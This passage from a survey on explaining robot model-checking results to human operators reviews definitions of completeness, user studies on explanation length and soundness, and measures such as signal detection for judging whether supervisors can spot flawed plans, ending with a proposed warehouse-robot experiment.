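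On the cases the researchers' program ranked as hardest, Qwen3.5 scored 0.85 out of 1, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.70 and Gemma 3 1B scored 0.43. Random answers scored 0.51. Two of the hardest questions were which action was worst and whether a group of states included one from which the goal was unreachable. An operator deciding whether to intervene would want to know both.

The models had to work out the answers from a description of the task, without seeing the model checker's results. The scores therefore don't measure how well the models would put a finished result into words, but they do show the risk when a model adds a reason of its own, such as "the western route is safer". A program could check each such claim with the model checker and remove the false ones before the operator sees the message. Gross and Spieker used the checker only to test the models, and their study had no human participants.

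### Why a faithful text can still be misunderstood

A round trip shows that another program can recover the facts from a text, but an operator may understand the text differently. Suppose one language model turns the button rule into "When someone presses the button, the robot will stop," and another turns this sentence back into □(button → ◇stopped). The formulas match, but an operator would expect the robot to stop at once. The check misses this difference because both models treat "will stop" as having no deadline.

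The compliance explanations can mislead in similar ways. Depending on the type of proof, "Verdict: YES" can mean either that the system is safe or that the verifier has found a violation. The published examples also refer to the rule only as "the property". An operator could read every state name correctly and still not know which rule the result concerns or whether the result is good.

The comparison may not detect a reversed verdict. The listed types of fact include states, their positions and some numbers, but not the verdict. In one worked example, all eight facts are states. If the program compares only the listed types, an explanation could change "safe" to "unsafe" and still count as sound.

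The words that connect the facts in an explanation can also add claims that aren't in the result. One certificate for an unreachable state contains only the starting state, but its explanation adds that the execution "explores nearby states" without finding a path. An operator might conclude that the verifier checked only nearby states and that a longer path could exist, when the result means that there is no path.

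Good writing can make such mistakes harder to notice. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reports that generated explanations of forecasts can be well written without being useful, and suggests that a coherent story may encourage trust even when the forecast is wrong. The readers in that study were language models, so it is only indirect evidence about people.

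## How much can be left out

An accurate explanation can still be too long for an operator to read in time. Researchers often call a shorter explanation "complete" if it keeps everything that matters. They have used at least four tests of completeness, and an explanation can pass one but fail another.

### Four meanings of "complete"

Three of the tests come from methods described earlier. Feng and colleagues require a sentence about the robot's action in each state of the counterexample. Rodriguez and colleagues measure how many of the certificate's facts a second program can recover from the text. Chakraborti and colleagues require that the robot's plan look best to the operator after the explanation, and Vasileiou and colleagues extend this to any conclusion, including a verdict. Under the fourth test, from *Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018), an explanation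 of an underwater vehicle's behaviour is complete if it gives every possible reason for that behaviour.

These tests give different results for the warehouse counterexample. Suppose a move north from the pick-up area ends in the human zone one time in ten. The operator knows the limit of 0.3 and can see the robot's route on a screen, but thinks every move succeeds.

| Explanation | Covers every state | Every fact recoverable | Verdict follows from what the operator now believes | Identifies every cause |
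|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four sentences by Feng and colleagues | yes | no | no | no |
| "A move north from the pick-up area ends in the human zone one time in ten." | no | no | yes | no |
| "The robot keeps going back and forth between the pick-up area and the cell to its north. Each time it leaves the pick-up area, it has a one-in-ten chance of slipping into the human zone." | no | no | yes | yes |
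| A list of all six cells, with the action in each and the probability of every outcome | yes | yes | yes | no |

The four sentences don't mention that moves can fail, so this operator would still see no reason for the verdict. The one-sentence correction fails three of the tests but supplies the missing fact. The test relies on the operator being able to work out how the risk adds up over several trips. The full list contains both causes but doesn't single them out, and an operator in a hurry is unlikely to finish it.

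An explanation that covers every state or fact stays close to the certificate. For an operator deciding whether to let the robot run, it is more useful to explain the causes of the result and correct any mistaken beliefs the operator has.

People don't meet such formal tests when they explain things themselves. In *Explaining Preference-driven Schedules* (2022), ten users of a staff-scheduling tool at J.P. Morgan wrote explanations of why a schedule didn't satisfy a preference. They took just over three minutes on average, and none of their explanations was complete, sound or optimal by the paper's definitions.

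### Explaining only the decisions that matter

A robot's route may contain hundreds of actions, most of them unimportant. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020) explains only the actions in critical states, where the choice of action makes a large difference. In its example, a robot crosses a map of 25 squares. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays where it is.

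The program first calculates a value for each action a in each state s:

ω(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · ρ(s′).

As before, P(s, a, s′) is the probability of reaching state s′, and ρ(s′) is the expected distance from there to the destination. A state is critical if

max ω(s, a) − min ω(s, a) > α,

where the maximum and minimum cover all the actions available in that state. Someone has to choose the threshold α.

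In grid 10, the robot can go east to grid 11 or south to grid 15. The expected distance to the destination is 5.555 from grid 11, 9.999 from grid 15 and 6.666 from grid 10.

ω(10, east) = 0.9 × 5.555 + 0.1 × 6.666 ≈ 5.67

ω(10, south) = 0.9 × 9.999 + 0.1 × 6.666 ≈ 9.67

The difference is 4, so grid 10 is critical when the threshold α is 0. If α were 5, the explanation would omit grid 10, and the operator would not learn that the choice there can lengthen the route by four grids. At α = 0, five of the 25 grids are critical, and four of those are on the robot's route. The explanation therefore shrinks from seven sentences to four, followed by "All other decisions result in equivalent routes."

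A choice that makes no difference to the quantity a program measures may still matter in other ways. In the nine-cell warehouse, a robot returning from the delivery area in cell 3 to the pick-up area in cell 8 can go through cells 6 and 5 or through cells 2 and 5. Both routes take three moves, but cell 6 borders the human zone and cell 2 does not. A program that compared only distances would classify the choice in cell 3 as unimportant and report to the operator that the routes were equivalent.

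The program can also add reasons. Going east from grid 10 gives a shorter route and leaves four choices at later critical states, compared with two for going south. The program then generates a sentence saying that the robot moves east "because it leads to the shortest and most flexible future route". The sentence omits the size of either advantage.

Chen and colleagues tested the explanations on 100 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person saw routes on three larger maps, with seven versions of the explanation for each route.

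| Version | Actions described | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | one | none |
| 3 | one | shortest route |
| 4 | one | most flexible route |
| 5 | every action on the route | none |
| 6 | critical actions only | none |
| 7 | critical actions only | shortest or most flexible route, or both |

Participants rated how well they understood each version and how far they trusted it to be correct. Adding a reason to a single action raised rated understanding. Describing only the critical actions, rather than the whole route, lowered both ratings, but participants spent less time on the text. The whole route was preferred by 57.7 per cent and the critical actions by 26.3 per cent. The version with critical actions and reasons also saved time, but it did not raise rated understanding, although Chen and colleagues had expected it to.

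The ratings don't show whether anyone understood the routes. People may feel they understand less when a text omits actions, even if those actions don't matter. Chen and colleagues suspect that the longer text seemed better supported because it contained more information. The shorter text also put the unfamiliar word "critical" in front of every grid number, which may have made it harder to read.

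There is also some doubt about the statistics, because the analysis treats 2,100 ratings as independent although each person gave 21, three for each version. In the worst case, if everyone responded to a version identically on all three maps, the correct F values would be about a third of those reported. For understanding, F would fall from 50.4 to about 17, still far more than chance would explain. For time, it would fall from 3.0 to about 1.0 (p ≈ 0.43), so the time saving could be due to chance. Comparing each person's responses with one another might instead strengthen the results, because it would remove differences in how generously people rate and how fast they read.

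Chen and colleagues also report only overall tests, which show that the seven versions differ somewhere but not which ones differ. One version had no explanation, and it may account for much of the difference in understanding and trust.

### Simplifying or leaving out

A designer can also shorten an explanation by replacing the system's real reasoning with something simpler. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) compares the effects of simplifying an explanation and leaving out parts of it. It defines soundness as how truthful each part of an explanation is about the system, and completeness as how much of the system the explanation describes.

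Their system recommended songs. It found artists through listeners with similar taste, then chose songs using 100 decision trees, which are branching series of questions about features such as loudness and tempo. Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight songs with explanations on paper in front of them, and said why they thought the system had chosen each one.

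| Version | Account of how the system chose songs | Similar listeners shown | System's confidence | Overview of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | the real set of 100 trees, with a sample shown | 15 | yes | yes |
| Medium | one simplified tree | 10 | yes | no |
| Sound but incomplete | the real set of 100 trees, with a sample shown | 5 | no | no |
| Complete but less sound | one question about one feature | 15 | yes | yes |

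Kulesza and colleagues scored each person from 0 to 10, based on correct minus incorrect statements about the system. Most people who used the medium version scored low, although the researchers had expected it to strike the best balance. The four people with the sound and complete version had three of the top four scores and were the only ones to describe correctly how the system chose songs. The sound but incomplete version produced some of the worst scores.

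With so few people, luck could produce this pattern. A particular group of four has about a 2 per cent chance of taking at least three of the top four places by luck, and the chance that any of the four groups does so is about 12 per cent. The second figure is fairer because the researchers had expected a different group to win. They describe the study as qualitative and report no significance tests.

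If users won't read a full explanation, Kulesza and colleagues recommend giving up soundness and keeping completeness. This advice doesn't carry over to verification results. An explanation that reduces 100 decision trees to one question is false, and a false reason could lead an operator to change the wrong thing. Some participants in the study noticed that the simple explanation seemed wrong, and their group gave the three lowest trust ratings. The participants were also learning how a system works in general, had most of two hours to do it, and risked only hearing a bad song.

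Chiyah Garcia and colleagues extended the comparison to underwater vehicles, which are closer to an operator's work. Their 21 participants all worked with software for these vehicles. They watched three videos in which a program answers a person's questions, such as why a vehicle is spiralling upwards. They then rated on a seven-point scale how much the answers increased their understanding.

| Answer | How such vehicles work | What this vehicle was doing |
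|---|---|---|
| Several reasons, in detail | 5.05 | 5.57 |
| One reason, in detail | 4.81 | 5.19 |
| Several reasons, briefly | 5.57 | 6.14 |

Here "less sound" has a milder meaning than it did for the songs. The brief answer gave a possible reason, that the vehicle was fixing its position by GPS, but omitted that this was to improve survey data. It was less detailed but contained nothing false, so the result is more relevant to verification.

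Showing only the most likely reason caused trouble when new data changed which reason that was. To people who had seen only the first reason, the program seemed to contradict its earlier explanation. The change surprised people less when the screen had shown several reasons from the start.

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues report that the brief answers with several reasons scored significantly higher than the other two. However, one of their test statistics is 17.8, about the highest value possible for three groups of seven. A value that high would require the groups' scores not to overlap, and they clearly did. The analysis probably counted several ratings from each person as if each came from a different person. The participants were also specialists, who could fill in missing detail that a warehouse operator might need. The study still gives some reason to mention every cause briefly before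 describing any of them at length.

### What extra words cost

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how different kinds of complexity in an explanation affect the people using it. They wrote sets of rules about which foods imaginary aliens like and which medicines suit them, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, check a given one, or judge whether changing one fact would change the recommendation.

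The team ran six experiments, testing each of three kinds of complexity once for food and once for medicine. They recruited 150 people for each experiment but excluded 533 of the 900 from the analysis, mainly because many failed the practice questions. That left 367.

| Change to the rules | Range tested | Approximate effect on answering time |
|---|---|---|
| More lines | 2 to 10 | 1 second per line |
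| More items in each rule's result | 2 to 5 | 2 seconds per item |
| More newly defined concepts | 1 to 5 | 6 seconds per concept |
| More repetition of the same conditions | 2 to 5 times | no significant effect |

New concepts slowed people down more than any other addition. People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a condition was given a name than when it was written out each time, even though the name made each rule shorter. An explanation that uses "human zone" three times may serve an operator better than one that introduces "region H".

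None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people could take longer instead of making more mistakes. In pilot studies, a time limit greatly reduced accuracy. An operator who can't take longer may therefore make more mistakes as complexity increases.

Of the two older studies, the one by Lage and colleagues transfers better to verification results, because its participants had to apply exact rules. The researchers measured how much added content or bad phrasing hindered participants. But every version of the explanation contained all the information needed for the answer, so the results don't show what happens when an explanation leaves something out.

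Work from 2025 and 2026 has not resolved the question, partly because much of it measures opinions. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) reports that people preferred concise explanations of a meeting schedule. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) reports that, for a robot that avoids objects, participants rated a version with richer information as more complete than another version (adjusted p = 0.046). These findings may not conflict, because adding reasons for a schedule is different from adding facts about an obstacle. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), rated completeness helped to predict satisfaction, while complexity was relatively independent of satisfaction.

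People may become less accurate when an explanation contains too many items. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which people were most accurate with eight concepts or fewer, although the most common preference was for fewer than 16. The study was about image recognition, so it does not establish a limit for robots.

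A language model may also leave out less if it receives better input. In *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026), a model explained the results of optimisation programs using either a minimal conflict or a graph of reasons. The graph raised average completeness from 64 to 84 per cent on one type of problem and from 69 to 85 per cent on another. On the first type, the explanations became longer but had a similar readability score. The score is calculated from sentence and word length, so it doesn't measure whether readers understood more.

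### Omissions that mislead

Leaving something out of an explanation may only remove detail, or it may lead the operator to a false conclusion, and the explanation's length is a poor guide to which has happened. Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023), in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, analysed responses from 238 members of the public who watched videos of a simulated inspection robot. In five videos, the robot failed to complete its mission. Participants said what they thought had happened, read an explanation, and then answered again.

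A control message only restated the robot's goal. The other messages combined the failed action, the actions before it and the reason for the failure, such as low power.

| Message | Correct answers, compared with the control | Confidence, compared with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Failed action only | no significant change | no significant change |
| Failed action and reason | higher | higher |
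| Failed action and earlier actions | no significant change | higher |
| All three | higher | higher |

Robb and colleagues found that describing the robot's actions without giving a reason made people more confident but no more accurate. In the published example, that description was also longer than the message that gave the reason but omitted the earlier actions. The four warehouse sentences, which leave out the slip, might give an operator the same misplaced confidence, although the study tested explanations of faults, not verification results.

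For a proof, logic can help to separate the two kinds of omission. Suppose a verifier has proved

A ⇒ (G₁ ∧ G₂),

where A is the assumption that the robot starts at the charging station and one move in ten fails. G₁ is the guarantee that its chance of entering the human zone is at most 0.3, and G₂ is the guarantee that it collects the parts before visiting the delivery area. Leaving out G₂ gives A ⇒ G₁, which is weaker but still true. Leaving out A gives G₁ ∧ G₂, which is a stronger claim than the verifier proved. The message has become shorter and now promises more.

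Other short phrases matter for the same reason. Leaving out "at most 0.3" can make a limited risk sound like no risk. Writing "the robot will break the rule" instead of "can break the rule" claims more than a verdict of "violated" supports.

A message can also mislead when everything it contains is true. If a robot satisfies three rules and violates a fourth, a message about the first three will make most people think the robot passed. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) warn that users may infer incorrect information that an explanation doesn't state, and they propose pairing explanations that compensate for each other. A program that decides what to leave out should therefore take into account what the operator will assume instead.

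| Left out | What an operator would probably assume | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The cells on the way to the pick-up area | The robot takes an ordinary route | Less detail |
| The exact risk, when the message says that it is over the limit | The risk is too high | Less detail |
| Moves can fail | Every move succeeds | The operator blames the wrong part of the plan |
| The proof covers only robots that start at the charging station | The proof covers any starting point | The operator relies on it after moving the robot by hand |
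| The model contains no people | The proof protects workers everywhere | A worker stands in the robot's path |

The assumptions behind a proof need not make the message very long. The papers surveyed by Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin stated about four each on average. An operator most needs to know the assumptions that people on site can see fail or cause to fail. A runtime monitor can check some of the others, and the message can leave those out if the monitor alerts the operator when one fails.

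### Short answers, groups and stated omissions

An explanation can be both brief and complete if it gives a short answer first and more detail on request. For the warehouse, the first layer could be the two-sentence explanation of the back-and-forth movement and the slips. The second could give the total risk and the assumptions behind it, the third could show the route on a map, and the last could contain the certificate. The operator may stop at any layer, so each one has to be safe to act on by itself, and any assumption that the operator could easily break belongs in the first.

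*Improving robot understanding using conversational AI* (2025) describes four levels of robot explanation, which are either brief or detailed and either include a justification or omit it. The results from the inspection robot and the underwater vehicles suggest starting with a brief explanation that includes a justification.

Kulesza and colleagues suggest layering but did not test it. Their participants had paper sheets and looked at the one about the current song almost every time. Two groups also received an overview of the whole process but seldom used it. Half of the people who referred to the overview described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet. In Chakraborti and colleagues' experiment, people often didn't ask for an explanation even when the plan looked worse than another on their own map. If detail is available only on request, the people who need it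 may therefore not read it.

Recent systems can shorten an explanation for a particular user, but the evidence so far comes from computer evaluations. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) reports that a robot's explanations became significantly shorter on request and stayed close in meaning to the original account. The paper acknowledges that a user study would give a more comprehensive analysis. The robot in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) cuts detail that its user may already know. If several weeks have passed since it explained something, it can mention when it did so. The evaluation used synthetic data, so it doesn't show whether people still remembered what the robot left out.

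Grouping similar steps also saves words. "The robot drives to the pick-up area" can replace three separate moves, and one sentence about a loop can replace 36 nearly identical paths. The grouped sentence must be true of every case the reader will take it to cover. The merged warehouse sentence about moving south fails this test because it also seems to cover cells outside the counterexample.

The timing results from Lage and colleagues are a reason not to invent names for groups. "Drives to the pick-up area" uses words the operator already knows, while "performs phase A" adds a concept to learn. However, the experiment didn't compare familiar names with new ones, and the researchers suggest studying familiarity in further work.

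The program can also state what it has left out. A specific notice such as "This check did not include people outside the human zone" identifies a danger that the operator can look for, while "Some details omitted" gives them nothing to act on. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the explanations of critical actions ended with a statement about all the other decisions, but people still trusted the version without reasons less than the full route. Every version limited to critical actions included that statement, so the study can't be used to tell whether it helped.

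Participants in the music study all had a full list of the information the system used, yet every one of them at some point assumed it used something else, such as the singer's tone of voice. One woman who had read the list several times still asked whether the system used the lyrics. A line at the end of the list saying that the system used nothing else might have helped, but the researchers didn't try one.

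## How to test whether an operator has understood

An explanation can receive good ratings and still leave an operator unable to spot a dangerous plan, so the choice of measure matters. The table ranks six measures from weakest to strongest by how closely each resembles the operator's work.

| Measure | Example for the warehouse robot | How someone could score well without understanding |
|---|---|---|
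| Rated understanding | "I understand why this plan breaks the rule." Agree or disagree? | By feeling informed |
| Recall | What is the highest risk that the rule allows? | By repeating a phrase from the text |
| Judging one behaviour | Does a robot that goes through cells 1, 4, 7, 8 and 9 obey "never enter the human zone"? | By checking that route and no other |
| Predicting the next action | The robot is in cell 5. Where will it try to go? | By learning a pattern without the reason for it |
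| Finding a flawed plan | Which of these plans should not run? | By rejecting anything unusual |
| Performance in the operator's own task | Does the supervisor let the robot run, change the plan or stop it? | By relying on a tool that catches the mistakes |

### Ratings, recall and single behaviours

Ratings show whether people like an explanation and might be willing to use it, but they are poor evidence of understanding. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people a series of curves and asked which of two labels a simulated AI would give each one. The label depended on whether a short section of the curve contained a peak or a valley. Highlighting covered that section exactly for some participants, and only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it for others.

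With the least accurate highlighting, participants predicted 52.5 per cent of the labels correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, yet 37 per cent of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With exact highlighting, they predicted 69 per cent correctly, and 59 per cent agreed that they understood. Participants' ratings rose with their prediction accuracy when the highlighting was exact (correlations of 0.28 to 0.43), but in the other groups the correlations were mostly near zero. Ratings are therefore least informative when the explanation is bad, which is when a designer most needs a warning.

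Recall questions show that someone has read the text and can retrieve a fact from it, but not that they can use the fact. Kumar and colleagues found that people answered questions about a correction and then failed to fix their plans. Recall questions are more useful at the start of an experiment. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), 27 people took two quizzes before supervising a simulated robot, one with feedback to make sure they all understood the task and one without feedback to measure their expertise.

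Judging a single behaviour is harder because the person has to apply the rule to a new case. But someone who correctly rejects one route into the human zone may not realise that the rule allows another. The first STL experiment by Siu and colleagues required participants to consider the full range of behaviours a rule allows, which a test of single behaviours does not.

### Predicting what the robot will do

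In a forward simulation test, people predict a system's next decision. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, lists it among the most prominent tests of understanding. People who only feel informed are unlikely to pass, but someone can pass with the wrong idea of how the system works. In the group with exact highlighting, 23 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels correctly. When Baer and colleagues asked these 23 people what the AI looked for, only 12 named the right feature, while 9 named a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. Some of the 9 may have known more than they could put into words, since the shape of a curve is hard to describe.

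An operator who predicts well for the wrong reason will make mistakes when something changes. A supervisor may learn that the warehouse robot goes south from cell 5 without realising that the danger comes from repeated trips to the pick-up area. A what-if question could reveal this misunderstanding, such as "Would the plan still break the rule if the robot delivered the parts after its first pick-up?"

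In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of explanations for group recommendations, participants took almost two minutes to answer each what-if question, about 50 seconds to make a prediction and under 40 seconds to decide whether a recommendation was wrong. They were most accurate at spotting wrong recommendations, but those questions had only two possible answers and the others had at least four. Raw scores from tasks with different numbers of options are not comparable, because 60 per cent is close to guessing with two options and far above it with four.

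Some experiments use a mixture of tasks, which gives a broader picture of understanding than a single kind of question would. *Why not both?* (2023) describes a test with nine multiple-choice questions about five aspects of understanding. People who had seen explanations were better at identifying what influenced the system's decisions, answering what-if questions and predicting what the system would decide than people who had seen only its predictions.

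Because a verified robot's moves can fail, the test should ask where the robot *could* end up and how often, not only where it will go. The best answer to "Where will the robot go from cell 8?" is "cell 5", and an operator who thinks every move succeeds will also give that answer. An operator who omits cell 9 when asked where the robot could end up has missed the cause of the violation.

Researchers sometimes test people before and after an explanation. In *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023), participants studied examples of a model's decisions and predicted its decisions on other cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same cases again. The paper attributes any improvement to the explanations alone, but seeing the examples a second time could itself improve the predictions. The Bosch experiment had a similar weakness. A control group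 that studies the examples twice without explanations would separate the two effects.

### Two operators with the same score

Asking participants to find flawed plans is an even stronger test, because they have to notice problems that nobody has pointed out. This test needs careful scoring. Suppose Ana and Ben each judge 100 plans, 50 of which are flawed.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans approved | 80% | 60% |
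| Flawed plans approved | 60% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Flawed plans approved, out of 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Good plans rejected, out of 50 | 10 | 20 |

Ana and Ben are each right 60 times, but Ana uses ten more flawed plans than Ben does. Signal detection analysis separates sensitivity from bias, which accuracy combines. Sensitivity (d′) is how well a person tells good plans from flawed ones, and bias (c) is how far the person leans towards one answer regardless of the plan.

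d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the share of good plans that the person approves, and F is the share of flawed plans they approve. z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.6) ≈ 0.253, z(0.4) ≈ −0.253 and z(0.8) ≈ 0.842.

- **Ana:** d′ = 0.842 − 0.253 ≈ 0.59, and c = −(0.842 + 0.253) / 2 ≈ −0.55.
- **Ben:** d′ = 0.253 + 0.253 ≈ 0.51, and c = −(0.253 − 0.253) / 2 = 0.

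A person who can't tell good plans from flawed ones has a d′ of 0, and one who approves 90 per cent of good plans and 10 per cent of flawed ones has a d′ of about 2.6. Ana and Ben are both poor judges, though Ana is very slightly better. She is more dangerous because her bias is negative, meaning she leans towards approval.

Accuracy becomes even more misleading when flawed plans are rare. If only one plan in ten is flawed, an operator who approves every plan scores 90 per cent. In that case, Ana's accuracy rises to 76 per cent while Ben's stays at 60 per cent, although Ana still approves one and a half times as many flawed plans as Ben.

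An explanation that helps people understand should raise their sensitivity, d′. A warning to be careful might remove Ana's bias without improving her sensitivity. She would then approve about 62 per cent of good plans and 38 per cent of flawed ones. That could be a worthwhile change, but a red border around the screen might achieve it too, without explaining anything.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes signal detection as a framework for studying the people who oversee AI. Langer and colleagues hold that effective oversight requires both detecting errors reliably and intervening effectively. Asking operators to judge plans on a screen tests only whether they can detect errors.

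### Performance in the operator's own task

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether prediction tasks and ratings can stand in for real decisions. A simulated AI judged whether the fat content of a meal was above a given level, and was wrong a quarter of the time. It explained its judgements either by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. One group of participants predicted what the AI would decide, while another saw the AI's recommendation and made the decision themselves.

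| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Prediction task: preferred this version | 62% | 38% |
| Decision task: preferred this version | 37% | 63% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Accuracy on the prediction task did not differ, but people who made the decision themselves caught more of the AI's errors when they saw similar meals than when they saw ingredient lists. They still preferred the ingredient lists, so a designer who relied on their preferences would have chosen the version with which they missed more errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They suspect that people have to study the explanation to make a prediction but can skip it when making a decision. Supervising a robot has little in common with judging a plate of food, but an operator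 can skip an explanation just as easily.

In *An Analysis of Displays for Probabilistic Robotic Mission Verification Results*, O'Brien and Arkin tested people on a task much closer to an operator's. Their verifier calculates the probability that a robot will complete a mission, for example by getting close enough to its goal in time. The 41 participants read about dangerous missions, ran the verifier and decided whether to send the robot or leave the job to a human team. All of them could see detailed graphs of the results, and three of the four groups also saw the overall probability summarized as a number, a bar or a symbol such as a thumbs-up.

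Three of the five missions had a clear right answer, because the robot was certain to succeed or certain to fail.

| Display | Right decisions | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs and a number | 28 | 2 |
| Graphs and a bar | 33 | 0 |
| Graphs and a symbol | 32 | 1 |
| Graphs only | 22 | 5 |

People without a summary got 19 per cent of these decisions wrong, compared with 3 per cent for people with one. O'Brien and Arkin report a significant difference between the four displays (p = 0.026). Their test treats the 123 decisions as independent, but each person made three, so one or two confused people could account for most of the five errors. The published totals also combine two mistakes that would have very different consequences, sending a robot that was certain to fail and holding back one that was certain to succeed. Readers therefore cannot calculate sensitivity or bias from them.

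The summaries saved no time, because most people looked at the graphs as well. O'Brien and Arkin had planned to show the summary first and the graphs on request. After the experiment, they recommended showing the full results with the summary beside them as a check. This is a reason not to hide all the detail behind a button, at least for people who have done a tutorial and have time to look.

*An Interface for Verification and Validation of Unmanned Systems Mission Planning* (2019) describes an experiment with a tool that lets operators give their goals to a model checker without learning temporal logic. People who had the tool planned missions more accurately than those who did not, but took longer. Self-rated workload did not differ.

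This is direct evidence that verification can help people who don't know formal methods, but weaker evidence that they understood the results. A planner could keep changing a plan until the tool reported no more problems, without learning what had been wrong. Researchers could test for understanding by taking the tool away afterwards and asking the planner to find the flaws in new plans. The extra time might also explain part of the improvement, since people who work longer on a plan may make fewer mistakes. A control group given the same amount of time would show how much of the improvement came from the extra time.

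*PAT-Agent* (2025) presents an interface that helps people build and verify models from descriptions in ordinary language. Its user study scored the share of properties for which a participant's model led to the expected verdict. This is a reasonable measure of whether people can produce working models with the interface, but it doesn't show whether they understand those models, because a faulty model can give the right verdict and a person can accept a good model without understanding it.

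### Confidence, thinking aloud and frozen simulations

An operator who is wrong but certain will not ask for help, as an unsure one might. Researchers can measure overconfidence by asking operators to rate their confidence after each decision and comparing the ratings with how often they are right. An operator who is 90 per cent sure each time but right 60 per cent of the time is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

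A person can be well calibrated without being able to tell which of their answers are likely to be wrong. If Ana were right 60 per cent of the time and said she was 60 per cent sure of every answer, her confidence would match her accuracy but wouldn't help anyone choose which decisions to check again. Researchers should therefore also compare a person's confidence in right answers with their confidence in wrong ones. They also need a scale that can be compared with accuracy. O'Brien and Arkin used a scale from 1 to 9, on which a 7 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right. They found no significant differences in confidence between the displays, so the group that made the most errors was not clearly less confident.

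Asking people to think aloud can reveal misunderstandings that don't show up in a score, but it may also change what they do. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to talk through the decision task, 8 preferred the explanations with similar meals, whereas most people who had done the same task silently preferred the lists. The researchers suspect that talking about an explanation makes people think harder about it. With 11 people, most of them graduate students, the reversal could also be due to chance or to who took part. Even so, using separate participants for thinking aloud and for measuring performance is safer.

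Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, suggest combining prediction tasks with interviews after the experiment. The interviewer can then ask participants for their reasons without affecting their predictions.

When an operator is supervising a moving robot, researchers can pause the simulation and ask questions. The usual method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). In *FleetScape* (2026), participants supervised 5, 10 or 15 simulated drones, and the researchers hid the interface during each pause so that nobody could look up the answers. For the warehouse robot, the questions could follow the three levels of situation awareness:

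- Which cell is the robot in?
- Which assumption behind the verdict no longer holds?
- What could happen on the next move?

Pausing the simulation to ask questions shows what the operator knows at that moment, without hindsight. But hiding the screen makes the questions test memory too, and a supervisor who knows where to look may not need to remember the robot's position. Repeated pauses can teach people what to watch for, so the times and questions should vary. Correct answers don't show that the operator would have acted in time, but the simulation can record whether they do. In the study of operator expertise, participants also rated whether their interventions were early, late or timely, and researchers could compare such ratings with the recorded times.

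### A test for the warehouse robot

Suppose a company wants to know whether a short explanation helps supervisors decide when to rely on a "satisfied" verdict. Nobody has yet run the test proposed below.

Supervisors see a plan for the warehouse robot, a map and a short description of the warehouse that day, then choose "run" or "hold for a new check". The verification verdict is "satisfied" in all 24 cases, so copying it doesn't help them choose. The cases differ in whether the verdict still applies and whether the plan accomplishes its task.

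| Kind of case | Number | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 6 | The robot is at the charging station and the floor is clear | Run |
| Harmless change | 6 | The robot has a new battery | Run |
| A stated condition fails | 9 | Someone has carried the robot to cell 6 | Hold |
| A flaw that the explanation does not mention | 3 | The planned route visits the delivery area before the pick-up area | Hold |

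The harmless changes show which operators hold everything that looks odd. The three flaws missing from the list of conditions show whether operators who read the list stop looking for other problems.

**The texts.** One group reads this explanation below each verdict:

"This result holds only if the robot starts at the charging station and at most one move in ten fails. The check did not include people walking into other cells."

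A control group reads a text of the same length, 30 words, that is true but doesn't help with the decision:

"The program checked every route the robot could take on the nine-cell warehouse map. It finished this morning and saved the result for the engineers."

Without a control text, any benefit could come from slowing people down or making them look at the screen for longer. But the control text might reassure people and make them approve more plans, which would make the explanation seem more effective than it is. A third group therefore sees only the verdict.

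The participants should be warehouse supervisors without training in formal methods, randomly assigned to the groups. If supervisors' true sensitivities (d′) have a standard deviation of 0.5, the sample-size formula used for the STL experiments gives about 35 people per group, or 105 in all, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 in d′ between two groups. An unbiased supervisor whose d′ rose from 1 to 1.5 would approve 23 per cent of flawed plans instead of 31 per cent. Each person should see only one text, because anyone who had already read the explanation would remember its conditions when reading the control text.

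Each case has a time limit of 30 seconds. Reading 30 words takes about 8 seconds, which leaves time to look at the map. If time runs out, the robot stays where it is and the case counts as "hold". The researchers should report these cases separately, because slow readers would otherwise look cautious.

The main measure is sensitivity. The researchers also record bias, the share of flawed plans approved, the time taken and confidence as a percentage. They ask people to explain their decisions only in the last four cases, after each decision, because asking earlier could change how people think. They collect ratings at the very end to learn whether supervisors would tolerate the text.

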